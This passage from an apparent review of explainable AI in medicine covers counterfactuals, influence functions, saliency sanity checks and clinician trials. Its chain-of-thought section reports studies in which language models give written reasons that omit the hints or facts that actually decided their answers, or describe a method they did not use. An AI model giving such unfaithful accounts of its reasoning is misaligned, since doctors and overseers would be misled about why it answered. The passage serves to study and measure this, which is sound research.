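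Raising a feature and removing it can also give very different impressions of its importance. In each of two language models, Ahsan and Wallace found an internal feature that responded to mentions of Black patients, but also to words such as "cocaine". When they raised it, the share of patients whom the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. None of the models' written reasons mentioned race. The increases show that the feature can affect the answer, but raising it may push the network into a state that ordinary notes never produce.

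Removing race-related features tests whether the models normally depend on them. When the models wrote fictional case histories of patients who abused cocaine, removing the features cut the share of Black patients from 88% to 46%. On five more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes, removing them had no effect on the racial difference in three and reduced it only slightly in the other two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, information about race may be spread across many internal features, some of which also carry clinical information. Removing them all could make the models worse at the medical task.

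## Explanations by counterfactual, by similar case and in words

People explain a decision by saying what would have changed it, pointing to a similar case or giving their reasons in words, and rarely by listing scores. Software can produce all three kinds of explanation for a black-box model.

### Finding the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the output to change. If a hospital uses the invented risk model to sound an alarm at a risk of 0.30, a patient with both signs has a risk of 0.45 and triggers it. If either blood pressure or lactate were normal, the risk would be 0.15 and the alarm would not sound. The patient therefore has two equally short counterfactuals, each changing one sign. Changing both would lower the risk to 0.05, but one change is enough to prevent the alarm.

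Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat this as a search for the altered patient *x*′ with the lowest value of

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the real patient, *f* is the model, *y*′ is the target output and *d* is the distance between the two patients. The weight λ sets how much a missed target adds to the loss, and the software raises λ until the prediction is close enough to the target. If the target is 0.15 and each sign switched off adds 1 to the distance, the loss is 0.09λ with the patient unchanged and 1 with one sign switched off, so the search switches off a sign once λ exceeds about 11.

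Wachter and colleagues calculate *d* by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adding up the results. Otherwise a change of 10 units would count the same for blood pressure, where it is ordinary, as for lactate, where it is enormous.

The choice of distance can change the answer. Suppose again that A and B can take any value from 0 to 1. If the distance is the sum of the changes, the shortest way to bring the risk down to 0.30 is to lower only one sign, by 0.5. If it is the sum of the squared changes, the shortest way is to lower both by about 0.28. Wachter and colleagues prefer the first kind because it tends to change few features, which makes the explanation easier to understand.

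The counterfactual method was tested on a small neural network that predicts diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight features. One woman's risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a test had been 154.3. Another woman would have needed different values for both glucose and insulin to reach the same score.

Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by entering the altered values. If the output changes as stated, the explanation is faithful, but it may cover very little of what the model does. A doctor who learns only that normal lactate would have prevented the alarm does not learn that normal blood pressure would also have prevented it. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving several different counterfactuals.

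They also warn that a model may depend on a feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged. In a model of law students' grades, the closest counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which revealed that the model's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, even though the model was the same.

### Changes that are impossible or do not help

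A search based only on distance can return values that make no sense. In Wachter and colleagues' first attempt on the law students, the search returned fractional and negative values for race. When the researchers restricted race to its two valid values, the search returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Rescaling the features brought the grades back into a normal range.

Useful counterfactuals are harder to produce for images. The smallest change that flips a network's diagnosis may be a pattern that people can barely see, because the altered image is no longer quite like a real one. A counterfactual for an X-ray therefore has to be a realistic X-ray to be useful.

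*Fair Recourse for All* (2026) calls a counterfactual valid if it changes the output, plausible if its values resemble real data, and actionable if it changes only features that the person is willing to change. "Plausible" here refers to how realistic the patient's altered values are, not how convincing the explanation sounds.

Developers can add constraints to the search. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) limits each feature's range and whether it can change. A rule could, for example, allow age to rise but not fall. Features also have to remain consistent with each other. *RealAC* (2025) gives an example of inconsistent changes, in which a person is advised to take more steps without walking any further. DiCE, a well-known program that returns several different counterfactuals, lets users set permitted ranges. Its search does not otherwise aim for realistic cases, according to *Actionable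 and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025).

The rules for which changes are permitted may matter more than the search method. In a test reported in *PACE* (2026), several methods searched the same set of permitted changes, and picking at random worked as well as the paper's own method. The test used one data set and hand-written rules, but a hospital comparing products should probably still ask first who wrote the rules and whether a clinician checked them.

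A realistic and permitted change may still not help the patient, as with a drug that lowers lactate without treating its cause. Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoid assumptions about causes, though they accept that medical professionals might need them to choose a treatment. Doctors can use counterfactuals to check data without such assumptions. If normal lactate would have prevented the alarm, an error in the lactate result could have caused it, so the doctor has a reason to repeat the test.

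### Similar past patients

Doctors often reason from earlier cases, and software can look for earlier cases that a network represents similarly to a new one. A developer runs every past patient's data through the network and stores the numbers from one of its late layers. For a new patient, the software computes that layer's numbers and retrieves the stored patients whose numbers are closest. This comparison plays no part in the prediction, unlike the comparisons in a prototype network.

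Finding similar cases requires little computing. Storing 1,536 numbers for each of 100,000 patients takes about 0.6 gigabytes. It is harder for the hospital to keep the old records available and have permission to show them.

The model's prediction for the closest past patient can be quite different from its prediction for the new patient. Suppose the layer has two numbers, and the risk score is four times the first and does not depend on the second. The new patient has the numbers (1, 0) and a score of 4. A past patient with (1, 1) has the same score, but one with (0.5, 0) is closer and has a score of 2. The software would retrieve the patient with (0.5, 0) unless the developer gave more weight to the numbers that affect the score.

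A few similar cases are also a poor guide to risk. At the invented hospital, 45% of patients with both signs die. If a doctor saw three of these patients chosen at random, there would be about a one in six chance that all three had survived and a one in eleven chance that all three had died. The software should therefore show how many similar patients it found and what happened to all of them.

### Influence functions

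Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training case without retraining the model. Suppose the model in the invented hospital estimates the risk for patients with both signs as that group's death rate, 45 out of 100. Without one of the patients who died, the rate would be 44 out of 99, so the predicted risk would fall by 0.0056.

The influence function estimates this change from the slope and curvature of the loss at the fitted model:

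change in prediction ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here *n* is the number of training cases, ∇ℓᵢ shows how the loss on case *i* changes with each parameter, and ∇*f*(*x*) does the same for the new patient's prediction. *H* describes the curvature of the average loss. In the example, the formula gives a fall of 0.0055, very close to the exact answer.

The estimate is much less accurate for large groups. Adding up the separate effects of removing each of the 45 patients who died gives an estimated fall in risk of 0.25, to 0.20. But if the hospital removed all 45, only survivors would remain and the predicted risk would be zero.

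The most influential cases need not resemble the new patient either. If the hospital uses the additive formula instead, patients with neither sign also affect the prediction for a patient with both. Removing one of the five deaths among patients with neither sign would raise that prediction by 0.0025. This happens because an additive formula has to fit all four groups with three numbers, and not for any medical reason.

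For a network with a million parameters, *H* has a trillion entries, so software can only approximate its inverse. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which is often untrue of large networks. Kancharla describes TracIn, which instead estimates a case's influence by following its effect on the parameters during training. Both methods need the training data, so a hospital usually cannot apply them to a vendor's model. They are most useful to developers, who can look for mislabelled or unusual cases and check each suspicious record directly.

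### Turning scores into prose

A language model can rewrite another method's output as text. Bokstaller, Altheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability*, built a chatbot that explains predictions of battery health. Boosted trees make the predictions, SHAP assigns each feature a score, and a language model adapted to the subject discusses the scores with the user. The researchers tested the chatbot, partly by surveying 61 people, and concluded that it made the predictions easier to interpret, especially for people with little experience of such methods.

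This adds a second possible source of error, because the text may misrepresent scores that may already misrepresent the prediction. For example, a chatbot might take the earlier SHAP score of 0.125 for low blood pressure to mean that correcting the blood pressure would lower the predicted risk by 12.5 percentage points, when the actual drop would be 30.

Bokstaller and colleagues want their chatbot to draw on subject knowledge as well as the scores. In medicine, such a chatbot might add that high lactate suggests a shortage of oxygen in the tissues. That is true, but the risk model contains only a number for lactate and nothing about oxygen. An earlier system, TalkToModel, makes invented claims less likely by using a language model only to interpret the question and then filling in a fixed template. Its answers are less flexible but easier to check against the scores.

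### When a language model explains itself

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers often treat this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 papers on such reasoning from 2024 and 2025. In 14 of the 35 medical papers among them, the methods or safety arguments depended on the text reflecting the model's real computation.

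A model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. A network can work towards an answer in several ways at once, but a written explanation gives one sequence of steps. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a more exact calculation, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

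That description is plausible and the answer is right, but the description is not faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same distinction for medicine. A model's reasoning can be medically correct and complete without having caused its answer, so scoring the text against a checklist cannot establish faithfulness. To test for faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the answer.

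### Removing the facts that a model cites

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared the facts that affected a model's answers with the facts its explanations mentioned. They used 30 questions about patients from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. For each question, a language model produced versions with one fact missing, such as the patient's vital signs. They collected 50 answers to each version and calculated how closely a fact's effect on the answers matched how often the explanations mentioned it. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The estimates are rough because there were so few questions, and Claude's score could plausibly lie between 0.01 and 0.59.

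One question described a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, and asked for the best long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other fact, but the explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had much smaller effects.

Two later studies removed cited facts one at a time and counted how often the answer changed. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and cited a supporting phrase from the question for each. Blanking out a phrase changed the answer only about 10% of the time. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi tested six other models on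 150 questions and found that removing a cited fact changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

The models may have used the other facts despite these low figures. Suppose the alarm in the invented model sounds at a risk of 0.10. For a patient with both signs, removing either one leaves a risk of 0.15, so the alarm still sounds. The test would count both signs as irrelevant, although removing them together would lower the risk to 0.05 and stop the alarm. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the reasoning.

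They also argue that the stated steps were often unfaithful because removing them helped more than it harmed. But they compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and there were far more right answers to begin with. Removing steps did more harm than good, lowering average accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points.

An answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited fact changed 39.8% of wrong answers and 21.2% of right ones. They suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. The models may instead have been less certain of their wrong answers, so almost any edit could change them. Repeating each unedited question and subtracting the changes that occur anyway would help separate the two explanations.

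One of their cases involved a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini correctly linked these to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited five reasons. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features did not. The researchers also counted "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" as reasons that affected the answer. Both are conclusions drawn from the case rather than facts given in it, so it is unclear what removing them from the question would mean.

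### Adding a hint

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by adding a cue that should not affect the reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question falsely stating that a particular option was correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
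| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

This is stronger evidence of unfaithful explanations, because the hint clearly changed most of the answers. In a clinic, a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter could act as a similar cue. A model could repeat the diagnosis and then list symptoms that seem to support it, and the doctor might mistake this for an independent second opinion. Not every cue changed the answers. When the correct answer to each of three sample questions was option B, the models showed almost no tendency to choose B in the next one.

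Models trained to reason at length seem to mention hints more often. According to Barez and colleagues, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models on 498 general and scientific questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The type of training predicted these rates better than model size did.

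A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a doctor who sees only the final answer would miss most of them. The exact rates are uncertain because Young found in related work that three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can omit a hint and still describe part of the real reasoning. They tested three small language models and found that at least 80% of the explanations did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% in one. Some of the text had therefore affected the answers even though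 it left out the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models produce many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. For hints hidden in the formatting, extra attempts made little difference. They conclude that many omissions result from compressing a complicated process into a short text.

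Their objection is sound as a point about measurement, and it rules out the conclusion that written reasoning is never connected to the answer. It is less reassuring for a doctor, who normally reads one explanation, not 16. If that explanation omits the fact that decided the answer, it misleads the doctor whether researchers call it unfaithful or incomplete.

Written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps to reach the answer. Bolla and colleagues found some support for this, since removing cited facts changed more answers on harder questions. But only 23 questions counted as hard, and the models' uncertainty could again explain the result.

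Unfaithful reasons can still be useful. Barez and colleagues describe the view that a textbook argument for a diagnosis helps a doctor verify it, even if the model reached it by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data. The doctor can check each claim against the patient's record and clinical guidelines. But this only checks the diagnosis, so it would not reveal a shortcut that gave the right answer for this patient and might fail for the next.

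## Whether post-hoc explanations are true to the model

A doctor can check an explanation against a patient's record to see whether it makes medical sense, but this does not show whether it describes what the model did. Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can fully describe what a model did, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere.

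This is a good argument against treating a surrogate as a copy of the whole model, but an explanation that is wrong for some patients may still be right for the patient at hand. The earlier three-leaf surrogate tree gives the wrong risk for patients with normal blood pressure but exactly the right risk for those with low blood pressure. An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. The statement "With normal lactate, this patient's risk would be 0.15" is true of the invented model, although it leaves out most of the formula.

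Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people who cannot tell which cases are wrong cannot trust it. A hospital that can run both the model and the surrogate can solve part of this problem by comparing their outputs for each patient. But the two can produce the same output for different reasons, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Suppose that abnormal blood pressure and abnormal lactate always occur together at some hospital, and that its black box uses only blood pressure. A surrogate that uses only lactate would match every prediction. A doctor who then found an error in a lactate result would wrongly expect the corrected value to change the model's risk estimate.

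Rudin gives the real example of COMPAS, a score US courts use to predict re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only features such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions". To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change the model or its input.

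### Randomizing a network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until no learned weights remained. A network with random weights cannot recognise a bird, so a heat map that explains how the trained network recognised one should change substantially when the weights are replaced.

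Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, barely did. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible, but whether a given pixel counted for or against the prediction became random.

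In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a digit looks like, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The maps that failed these tests looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. People who judge a map by whether it picks out the right object could therefore mistake an outline of the image for an explanation of the model.

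Two later papers dispute how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that when a picture contains a single object, even a random network may respond most strongly to that object. The maps before and after randomization could then look alike and both be correct. To avoid this, they designed tasks for which they knew the right map. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the relevant photograph when the network had been trained on the task, and highlighted both photographs when it had not. These results come from example pictures, so they are evidence that guided backpropagation can depend on the model but don't measure how often it does.

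Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a map of random speckles scores very well on the randomization test because it looks different every time, even though it explains nothing. They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the later layers are randomized. If the early layers of a network filter out the grass in a picture, no later layer can respond to it, whatever its weights, so the grass should stay dark on the map. When they blurred parts of images and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, which is the reverse of their ranking on the randomization test.

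Despite these objections, the test can still catch a method whose explanations don't depend on the model on a particular task. It cannot rank methods, and a method that passes may still be unfaithful. Results also vary on medical images. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied the test to eight heat-map methods on chest X-rays. Five failed on a network that detects collapsed lungs, but only two on one that detects pneumonia. Guided backpropagation passed on both. A hospital would therefore need to repeat the test on its own model and images.

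### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

Arun and colleagues also measured how well the maps matched the areas experts had marked as diseased. A map scores 1 if it ranks every pixel inside the marked area above every pixel outside it.

| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat-map method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
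| Average of the experts' markings on other X-rays | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is the same map for every patient, made without using the patient's X-ray. It did as well as or better than most of the heat maps. Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, did significantly better. But XRAI failed the randomization test on both data sets, so the method that was best at finding disease was not clearly explaining the network.

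*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists outlined it again to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method. On average, its overlap with the first outlines was 26.6% lower than the second group's. Its hit rate, which is how often the most highlighted point fell inside the outline, was 29.4% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, and generally did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Its overlap was higher than the second group's on two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), where it was 56.1% higher.

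The network detected support devices such as tubes very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point on its Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. The map may misrepresent a network that does rely on the device, or it may correctly show that the network relies on something else. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell which from the outlines alone.

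In a later study using the same outlines, Wienholt and colleagues measured an average hit rate of 0.376 for Grad-CAM, 0.485 for their interpretable square-based model and 0.814 for radiologists. The scores of the squares determine that model's prediction exactly, so its map has no explanation error at the level of squares, but the map's hottest point still missed the outline about half the time. A low hit rate is therefore weak evidence that a map is unfaithful. A radiologist marking an enlarged heart, for example, outlines the whole heart, while a network may need only its edge.

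Wienholt and colleagues also describe a hypothetical network that detects fractures only from a letter "R" on the X-ray, because every X-ray in its data that shows a fracture has one. A map that highlights the letter would be completely faithful to the network but would never mark a fracture, so it would score lower than a map that highlights bones at random and sometimes marks one.

Agreement with radiologists can be much higher. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the radiologists' outline 91% of the time on 912 CT images, with an average overlap of 0.72. This suggests the poor results on chest X-rays do not apply to all images and networks. But a map that matches the tumour could still omit other things the network used, such as the scanner's settings. If a hospital mainly wants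 software to show where the disease is, Arun and colleagues advise using a network trained to locate it.

### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Of the data scientists interviewed for Krishna and colleagues' *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they ran into this in their daily work.

Two methods can both compute their scores correctly and still rank the signs differently, as well as giving them scores of different sizes. Suppose the invented risk model had a third sign, confusion, which always adds 0.25 to the risk. A patient with all three signs has a risk of 0.70. Switching off low blood pressure or high lactate lowers the risk by 0.30, and switching off confusion lowers it by 0.25, so confusion ranks last. But the Shapley values, compared with a patient who has none of the signs,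 are 0.20 for blood pressure, 0.20 for lactate and 0.25 for confusion, so confusion ranks first. A doctor who asked for the main reason would get a different answer from each method, and would have to ask a more exact question to choose between them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem (2023)* proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more, to a degree the developer controls. This could reduce some confusion for users, but methods that agree can still be wrong in the same way.

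Explanations can also change when a developer retrains the model on the same data. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. Suppose again that the two signs always occur together. One training run might produce the formula 0.05 + 0.40A and another 0.05 + 0.40B. The formulas make the same predictions for every patient, but blood pressure matters most in the first and lactate in the second. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one formula or rank the two signs equally.

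In a survey of 77 public data sets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. Their remedy is to average SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models, which cut the rate of reversals to below 1% but gives tied scores to interchangeable features. In the example, each sign would get about the same average score. That is useful to a researcher who wants to know which signs carry information about risk, but it is the wrong answer for a hospital that uses the first formula and wants to know what it does, because that formula ignores lactate entirely. The instability is in the models rather than the explanations, because someone reading the two formulas directly would see the same reversal. A hospital that checks whether its model relies on ethnicity, for example, would therefore have to repeat the check after every retraining.

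People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, as earlier work that Adebayo and colleagues cite demonstrated.

### What attribution scores cannot reveal

Many people read a positive score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the prediction, and a score of zero as a sign that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither conclusion is safe in general. Their result applies under these conditions:

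- The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline.
- If the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own curve and its own values.
- The feature varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in a given way near the patient and follow almost any series of straight lines further away. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

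SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. When the others also hold, someone who sees only the scores cannot be sure of doing better than chance at telling whether the model's output rises or falls with the feature near the patient's value, or whether it responds to the feature at all.

Suppose two models predict risk from lactate alone. A normal lactate is 1, and a patient's is 4. In the first model, risk rises steadily from 0.05 at a lactate of 1 to 0.35 at 4. In the second, it rises from 0.05 at 1 to 0.45 at 3, then falls to 0.35 at 4. Lactate scores 0.30 in both models, because the scores must add up to the difference in risk between the patient's lactate and a normal one, and lactate is the only feature. But if the patient's lactate fell to 3.9, the risk would fall to 0.34 in the first model and rise to 0.36 in the second. The plain gradient at 4 is 0.10 in the first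 model and −0.10 in the second, so it would distinguish them, but it would not describe how risk changes further from 4.

A Shapley value of zero can be just as misleading. In the earlier example, the risk is 0.9 for patients with exactly one sign and 0.1 for everyone else. When a patient with both signs is compared with one who has neither, each sign raises the risk by 0.8 if it changes first and lowers it by 0.8 if it changes second, so both Shapley values are zero. But removing either sign from the patient who has both would raise the risk from 0.1 to 0.9. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment, a conclusion that cannot be drawn from those values alone.

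The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP will mislead people about most hospital models, and SHAP correctly describes linear ones. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average in tests on eight standard data sets of tables and images. They recommend choosing a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. A doctor who wants to know how a risk score responds to lactate could have the software recalculate the score with lactate set to 3, 3.5, 4.5 and 5. This requires access to the model but no explanation method, and it answers the question directly for the values tested.

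### Testing SHAP and LIME on a readable model

Researchers can check an explanation method most directly by running it on a model whose workings they already know. Bin Tareaf and colleagues did this with the EBM from their heart-attack survey, a readable model that had been about as accurate as the black boxes. They calculated the true importance of each feature from the EBM's curves and grids, then ran KernelSHAP and LIME on the model as if it were a black box.

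Kendall's tau measures how closely each method's ranking of features matched the true ranking. It is the share of feature pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so perfect agreement gives 1 and a random ranking gives about 0. KernelSHAP scored 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500, which means that, if there are no ties, it put 86% and 93.5% of pairs in the right order. LIME stayed at about 0.63, or 81% of pairs, however many samples it had. The overlap between LIME's ten most important features and the true ten was 0.45, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so LIME found about six of the ten.

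The methods were explaining the EBM itself, so these errors cannot come from comparing two different models. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from different definitions of importance, which more samples would not remove. SHAP, for example, divides each interaction between the features involved, while an EBM keeps it as a separate term. The researchers also ran TreeSHAP on boosted trees, and the resulting ranking had a tau of 0.884 with the EBM's. But the true ranking of features may differ between the two models, so this figure is a poor measure of TreeSHAP's accuracy.

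The EBM was probably an easy test, because it contains no interactions among three or more features, and attribution methods agree best when models have few interactions. But the test measured rankings for the model as a whole, while a doctor usually sees scores for one patient. KernelSHAP's result is good enough for a rough list of what matters in this model, but LIME's is not. A developer who relied on LIME to look for leaked or unsuitable features could overlook several of the most important ones.

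### The medical critique and a reply

In 2021, two groups of critics argued that post-hoc explanations would not deliver what medicine expected of them. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues called the explanations "fool's gold", arguing that they are after-the-fact rationalisations that give doctors only the feeling of understanding. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi and colleagues argued that explaining an output does not justify it. Even a perfect account of how a network diagnosed pneumonia would not show that the patient has pneumonia. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) set out both critiques and reply to them in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*.

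The second point is right, and it applies to readable models too. The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk had an exact explanation, but following its predictions would still have been dangerous. The first point is right about some methods. But LIME and SHAP calculate their scores from the model's own outputs, and KernelSHAP's ranking of the EBM's features was far better than chance. It therefore goes too far to say that an explanation matches the model's reasoning only by chance, which is what the critics' case implies according to Hatherley and colleagues' summary.

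Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are approximate but argue that they can still be useful. Like Lipton, they point out that human experts' explanations are often unfaithful too, and they add that people rely on them anyway. They also cite the philosopher Páez, who notes that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Neither argument shows that any particular explanation is useful. An idealised model in physics is valuable because its predictions have held up in tests, and a heat map or a set of scores would need similar testing before people could trust it.

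Several parts of the reply are therefore empirical claims. One is that explanations help users predict how a system will respond when its input changes, and Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations had this effect. Such experiments also test faithfulness indirectly, because people can hardly learn to predict a model from explanations unrelated to it. But the result applies to the models and methods tested, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a reason not to assume that it holds for others. The claims that explanations make doctors more accurate, or better at spotting the system's mistakes, also depend on trials. Hatherley and colleagues cite favourable trials, including a study of radiologists, and acknowledge others in which explanations increased overreliance or worsened joint performance.

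Their claim about justification depends less on experiments. A doctor can have a good reason for a decision even if the model's output was based on something else. Suppose a black box sounds an alarm because of a patient's blood pressure, but the explanation attributes the alarm to high lactate. High lactate may still be a good reason to examine the patient at once, and the doctor can record it as such. The explanation fails when the doctor uses it to predict what the model will do. If a repeat test shows normal lactate, the alarm will continue, and the doctor will not know why.

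Hatherley and colleagues recognise this difficulty, giving the example of a manager who rejects a proposal for fear that it would change their own role, but cites the budget as the reason. The budget may be a good reason, but finding more money would not change the decision. Hatherley and colleagues suggest supporting post-hoc explanations with information about who built the system, what data it learned from, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. A hospital can check most of this information without knowing how the model reached any single prediction, and the information would be useful even if the explanation were wrong.

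## What explanations do to doctors' decisions

To find out whether explanations help doctors, researchers need to compare the decisions doctors make when an AI system explains its advice with those they make when it gives the same advice without an explanation. A comparison with doctors working alone mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice.

The two comparisons produced very different results in a 2024 trial by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, report that the neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The explained system therefore added 6.0 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 0.8 compared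 with the prediction alone, which was not statistically significant. If every neurosurgeon graded every scan, 0.8 points is about 7 decisions out of 875. Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the heat map, 31% changed for the worse. They always saw the heat map after responding to the prediction, so the trial does not show what would happen if both appeared together.

### Two reviews from 2026

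Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of the studies measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

The results for trust were just as mixed. Of ten studies, four found that explanations increased trust or similar attitudes, three found a decrease and three found no effect. In two of the three that found a decrease, trust fell when the system explained wrong advice, which can be a good sign.

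A count like this gives a small study the same weight as a large one, and "no effect" may only mean that a study was too small to detect one. Still, the count is hard to reconcile with the idea that explanations reliably help. The evidence also comes almost entirely from surveys and simulations. Only 2 of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers had made up the AI's advice.

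Ud Din and colleagues' review of 51 medical imaging studies looks more favourable. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions or accuracy, they class 23 as positive, 6 as mixed, 4 as showing no effect and 1 as negative. However, they accepted either unexplained AI or no AI as the baseline and don't separate the two in these totals, so a positive result doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation helped. One of their main positive examples is the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, most of which came from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation.

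Most of the studies were also weak. About two-thirds had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

### Results by type of explanation

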